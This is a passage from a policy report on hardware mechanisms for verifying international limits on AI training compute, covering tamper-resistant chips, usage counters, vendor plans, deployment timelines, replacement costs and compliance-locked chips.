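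An attacker can use a voltage glitch, a brief disturbance of the chip's power supply, at the exact moment when the chip checks its firmware's signature. This can make a failed check count as a pass. Petrie and Aarne say that designers commonly defend against this by repeating important steps and comparing the results. However, if the flaw is in the read-only code that runs first, fixing it requires a new chip.

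A new chip could also record how long it has run without approved firmware. Baker and colleagues suggest a counter that goes up with every such clock cycle and that nobody can turn back. It has to be large enough not to wrap around to zero. At 2 billion cycles per second, a 32-bit counter would wrap around in about two seconds, and a 64-bit counter in 292 years.

The signed workload certificates described earlier need the same kind of storage, so that the operator can't erase the record of a job by restarting the machine. If the certificates worked, they would be more precise than power meters or network taps.

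### Packaging that destroys the chip

A new chip could have tamper protection built in. Petrie and Aarne describe antifuses, which are tiny, initially open connections that a high voltage permanently closes. Designers could scatter thousands or millions of them across the chip and make the chip work only if the right ones were open. When a sensor detected tampering, the chip would close many of them at once, permanently disabling itself.

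This is harder to defeat than an enclosure around the server, because an attacker would need specialised equipment, such as a focused ion beam, to alter circuits on the chip. But a false alarm would destroy an expensive GPU.

### Which changes have vendors announced?

| Change | Published plans |
|---|---|
| Encrypted links between GPUs | Available on Blackwell and Rubin |
| CPU and GPU in one protected system | Part of Rubin |
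| Trusted I/O | Intel and AMD have versions; NVIDIA's plans are unclear |
| Open-source root of trust | NVIDIA helped develop Caliptra, but no GPU is confirmed to use it |
| Encrypted GPU memory | Unclear for Rubin |
| CPU memory with replay protection | None known for current server designs; AMD considers physical attacks out of scope |
| GPU report tied to a virtual machine | None known |
| Permanent secure boot and usage logs | None known |
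| Self-destroying package | None known |

Vendors can sell the changes at the top of the table because they help cloud customers keep secrets, but few customers would pay for permanent logs.

The Chip Security Act, the American bill on location checks to curb smuggling, could give vendors a reason to make the private keys on their chips harder to extract. Scher and Thiergart say that the main security requirement for such checks is a private key that nobody can extract. A treaty could use these better-protected keys too.

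### How long would it take?

In a report dated November 2024 and republished in June 2025, Scher and Thiergart estimate that adding a security processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers would take one to three years. They estimate two to five years for new chips with stronger security, including the time for those chips to become a large share of the world's AI computing.

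Petrie and Aarne are less optimistic about new chips. They allow one to four years to change all the leading designs. They then add 2.7 to 3.9 years, based on an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, for the previous generation to stop being useful for frontier development:

shortest: 1 + 2.7 = 3.7 years

longest: 4 + 3.9 = 7.9 years

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that rules built into chips may take several years to develop and deploy.

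Much of the gap between the two estimates comes from different political assumptions. Scher and Thiergart assume a worldwide effort comparable to the American response to the September 11 attacks. They call their assumptions "very optimistic" and have low confidence in most of their figures. Petrie and Aarne count from when the manufacturer begins active work, and assume that old chips lose their importance at the usual commercial pace. Petrie and Aarne's estimate is the better guide unless governments treat the problem as an emergency.

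Neither clock seems to have started. If serious work began in January 2027, the estimates would give these dates:

| Change | Estimate | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| Added processor and enclosure | Scher and Thiergart: 1–3 years | 2028 to 2030 |
| New AI chips | Scher and Thiergart: 2–5 years | 2029 to 2032 |
| New AI chips | Petrie and Aarne: 3.7–7.9 years | Late 2030 to late 2034 |

#### Does the evidence from 2026 change the estimates?

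Most of the evidence points towards a longer timeline. NVIDIA's delays in supporting confidential computing on Blackwell show that customers can wait more than a year after the hardware ships for a security feature. The attacks on CPU memory have also added to the work, because Intel or AMD would have to redesign their processors too, on their own schedules.

Some evidence suggests that new chips could come sooner. Nvidia's Rubin platform shows that a vendor can encrypt the links across a whole rack when customers want it, and developers report prototypes of tamper-proof hardware. AI could also shorten the design stage. Baker and colleagues note that it may make formal verification (a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification) cheaper and more widely usable. AI would do less to speed up manufacturing or the installation of millions of chips in data centres.

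Petrie and Aarne wanted their system ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030. New AI chips have almost certainly missed that date. Many of those data centres will open with chips that lack the features, and may still be in use after 2030.

### What would replacement cost?

Baker and colleagues illustrate the cost of replacing insecure chips with a simple calculation:

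4 million GPUs × $30,000 = $120 billion

The $120 billion figure applies the price of an H100 to all of the estimated 4 million data-centre GPUs that NVIDIA shipped in 2023. Only about 0.5 million of those were H100s, which would cost $15 billion to replace at the same price. The figure is therefore too high for the frontier chips of 2023, but it is too low for today's stock.

The table gives a rough update, starting from the upper end of the same source's forecast of 1.5 to 2 million H100s for 2024. One column is based on the assumption that yearly shipments of H100s and later GPUs stayed flat after 2024, and the other on the assumption that they doubled every year.

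| | Flat after 2024 | Doubling after 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Shipped in 2023 | 0.5 million | 0.5 million |
| Shipped in 2024 | 2 million | 2 million |
| Shipped in 2025 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Shipped in 2026 | 2 million | 8 million |
| Total | 6.5 million | 14.5 million |
| Cost at $30,000 per GPU | $195 billion | $435 billion |

The doubling column is probably more accurate, given how fast NVIDIA's revenue has grown. But the total leaves out other companies' chips, and newer GPUs may cost more than $30,000.

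Replacing only the CPUs would be much cheaper. If all these GPUs were in eight-GPU servers, and new CPUs and a board cost $30,000 per server, the total would be an eighth as much, or about $24 billion to $54 billion. Grace-based racks would raise the total.

#### Would normal replacement be enough?

If companies are going to buy new chips anyway, the extra cost is only that of the added security features. Suppose every new GPU had them from January 2027 and shipments kept doubling. Companies would buy 16, 32 and 64 million GPUs over the next three years, so by the end of 2029 the share with the new features would be

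112 / (112 + 14.5) ≈ 89%

With flat shipments of 2 million a year, the share would be only 48%.

For a rule about the most advanced models, 89% might be enough, because the older chips would be too slow to compete. A fixed limit on training is different, because the old chips could still exceed it. One percent of the 14.5 million older GPUs is 145,000. At 40% of full speed, they would reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations used earlier in about five hours:

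10²⁴ / (145,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 17,000 seconds

Under such a limit, governments would have to destroy the old chips, lock them away or monitor them by other means.

An agreement that depends on replacing old chips could also slow their replacement. Petrie and Aarne point out that old chips stay important for longer if growth in computing slows, and a treaty that restricted training would reduce demand for new chips. Export controls would add to the delay, because a country can't replace its old GPUs with new ones it isn't allowed to buy. The United States might have to let China buy the secure versions.

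### Chips that enforce the rules

Chips with these features could block forbidden work as well as keep records. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* argues that prevention is better than detection, because inspectors at a data centre would find no physical traces of a forbidden computation. Baker and colleagues call chips that block such work "compliance-locked". With the licensing described earlier, for example, the chip slows down unless the verifier renews its licence after seeing its records.

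This would help with hidden data centres, since an undeclared chip would soon become useless. But somebody would first have to make sure every factory built the lock into its chips, and find the older chips that lack it.

A rival could misuse the lock by withholding renewals during an unrelated dispute, and anyone who stole the licensing key could unlock chips for forbidden work. Even without misuse, if one renewal in 10,000 failed by mistake, a 10,000-GPU cluster would lose an average of one GPU, and possibly the whole server containing it, each time it renewed all its licences.

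Requiring several governments to approve each decision helps only if the agreement sets the right default for when they disagree. If the United States and China must both sign every renewal that keeps chips running, either can shut down the other's chips by refusing. If both must instead sign any order to disable chips, a country that breaks the rules can block its own punishment.

Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise for countries that want verification without this risk. A small, known set of the prover's own chips would issue the licences, and the verifier would monitor all communication with them. The verifier could see how many chips were in use but could not turn any off. The prover would keep spare licensing chips in secure places in case of sabotage.

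### Does verification have to wait for new chips?

Part of **the case that current chips can't be made robust** is that the same chip runs the AI workload and helps to check it, so better security can mean delaying or replacing the whole chip. Hardware flaws are also usually permanent. Baker and colleagues conclude that without a major effort, which might include replacing millions of chips, verification through the chips' own features will probably have unrepairable flaws. Scher and Thiergart also think existing chips are probably insecure, because the chips don't seem to have been tested extremely rigorously.

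The 2025 attacks support this view, but mainly for CPUs. Nobody seems to have published a way to extract an H100's signing key, though attackers have had an easier target.

**Baker and colleagues leave open the possibility that current chips are secure enough.** To hide a large training run, an attacker may have to tamper with many machines, keep its staff quiet and avoid leaving traces that inspectors would notice. Petrie and Aarne think software that relies on today's TEEs may be enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to conceal a major effort to defeat the checks. But they doubt it would stop a sophisticated attacker with unrestricted physical access. Much therefore depends on whether inspectors and enclosures can restrict that access.

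**Verification could also start with other methods** while companies develop better chips. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up chip registries and limits on network bandwidth in less than a year, given enough political will. Petrie and Aarne see TEE-based software as a stopgap for international use, backed by tamper evidence, extra sensors and intelligence agencies. This software would also let researchers develop automated checks that later move to dedicated hardware.

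This approach's margin for error shrinks over time. Baker and colleagues expect devices outside the chip to suit the early years of an agreement best, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing. Suppose the computing needed for a dangerous model halves every year. A verifier that can tolerate 8% undeclared computing today could tolerate only 1% three years later, even if the prover bought no new chips. By then, the verifier might need the precision of records made inside the chip. On most of these estimates, the companies would have to start now on designing chips that can make such records.
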